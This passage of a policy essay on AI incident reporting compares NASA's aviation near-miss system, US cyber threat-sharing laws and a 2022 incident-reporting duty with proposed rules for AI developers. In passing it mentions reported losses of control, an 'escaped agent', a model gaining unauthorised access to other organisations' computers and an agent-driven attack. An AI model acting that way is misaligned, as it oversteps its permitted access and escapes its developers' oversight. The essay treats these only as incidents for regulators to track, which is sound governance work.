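On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

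The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report near misses, but many didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. The system works in four steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other worker describes the problem to NASA, usually within ten days.
2. NASA analysts read the report and may call the person for details.
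3. They remove everything that identifies the person.
4. They issue warnings about urgent dangers and add the report to a public database.

If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation. But it normally waives the fine or suspension if the person reported on time and the mistake was unintentional. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, and airlines must report accidents separately.

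People have filed more than two million aviation safety reports with NASA, which says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Nobody can say how many lives the reports have saved, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period. The volume alone is good evidence that workers will report mistakes when a neutral body handles the reports and penalties are limited.

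The system also shows that collecting reports isn't enough. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found existing records of more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there. The FAA hadn't acted on the pattern in time.

Most of the losses of control that OpenAI reported to California apparently harmed nobody, so AI has plenty of near misses to study. A neutral body could look for patterns in them across companies. CAISI, which can't fine anyone, could take the role NASA has in aviation incident reporting, but its closeness to the White House might make developers doubt its neutrality.

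AI development differs from aviation in several ways that weaken the comparison. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but it would be hard to conceal which of five developers a report came from. Pilots value leniency because they can lose their licences, whereas AI researchers have no licences and mostly fear their employers. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while a developer's staff may be far from the people their model harms. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, so an old report stays useful for longer than one about a model that its developer will replace next year.

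### What happened when companies could share cyber threats

The 2015 cybersecurity law had weaker results. The Department of Homeland Security built an automated system for exchanging threat data, but its inspector general reported in 2024 that the amount shared fell 93 percent from 2020 to 2022. A major federal contributor had stopped sending data because of security concerns. The figure covers only one government system, and companies may have shared more through private groups. Still, it suggests that removing legal risk alone doesn't give companies a reason to contribute, which fits the "protection only" row of the calculation.

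Companies also couldn't count on the protection. The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. A lawyer deciding whether to approve a disclosure has to consider whether the protection will still exist when someone sues.

This comparison probably makes sharing look easier than it would be for AI. A typical cyber warning lists a hacker's internet address or a piece of malicious code, so it describes the attacker's behaviour. Companies will be slower to share a report of an escaped agent, because it describes the developer's own failure.

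A 2022 American law combines a duty with a protection. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, must report major cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours. In return, private parties can't use the report as evidence in court, and regulators can't base a penalty on it alone. This is the closest American match to the "both" rows, but nobody yet knows how well it works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) complained that officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report, four years after the law passed. It expects similar trouble with the term "critical safety incident".

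### Will duties replace candour with paperwork?

Once a report is compulsory, a company's lawyers will want to write it. They may disclose only the minimum, which the four-item state forms make easy, and tell engineers to stop talking informally with officials in case a remark contradicts the report. OpenAI's allegedly thin replies to California's subpoenas are weaker evidence that companies would disclose so little, because a routine report is less threatening than an investigation.

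Raising the fines could lead companies to report too much. Banks must report suspicious payments, and the economist Előd Takáts argued that when fines are too high, they report almost anything to protect themselves, and investigators can't find the important cases. There are too few AI developers to produce millions of reports as banks do, but a few hundred vague ones could overwhelm an office with one full-time employee.

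Supporters of legal duties can point to aviation, where compulsory accident reports and confidential near-miss reports have coexisted for 50 years. The European Commission also planned to continue informal talks with developers alongside enforcement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. When sharing was voluntary, few companies could show that they had told a government anything that wasn't already public.

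The objection is therefore more useful as advice on how to write a duty than as a reason not to have one. Legislators could require a short notice within days and a fuller technical account a month later, when the engineers know what happened. They could define incidents by what the model did, such as gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, rather than by whether anyone was hurt. Officials would also need the right to ask follow-up questions.

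### Will protections shield negligence?

Legal protection for disclosure can help a company more than the public, as a case in aviation shows. Alongside NASA's system for individuals, the FAA lets airlines avoid fines for violations that they report and fix. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed under this scheme that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor who was friendly with the airline let it keep flying them for several more days. Two FAA inspectors eventually took the matter to Congress, and Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

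A government could reduce this risk by attaching conditions to leniency. NASA's scheme excludes crimes and deliberate violations, and the FAA's requires airlines to fix what they report. An AI law could also require a second official to approve any leniency, since one supervisor was able to grant it in the Southwest case. Whistleblower rules also help, because the FAA's own inspectors exposed that failure.

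The most important choice is whether to protect only the report or also the conduct it describes. Under the 2022 cybersecurity law, a victim can't use the company's report in court but can still use its server records, emails and witnesses. If a similar rule had covered OpenAI, California could have sued it over the Hugging Face attack and used the agents' logs to prove its case. Under a promise never to penalise reported incidents, OpenAI could have blocked the suit by sending Cal OES a one-paragraph report.
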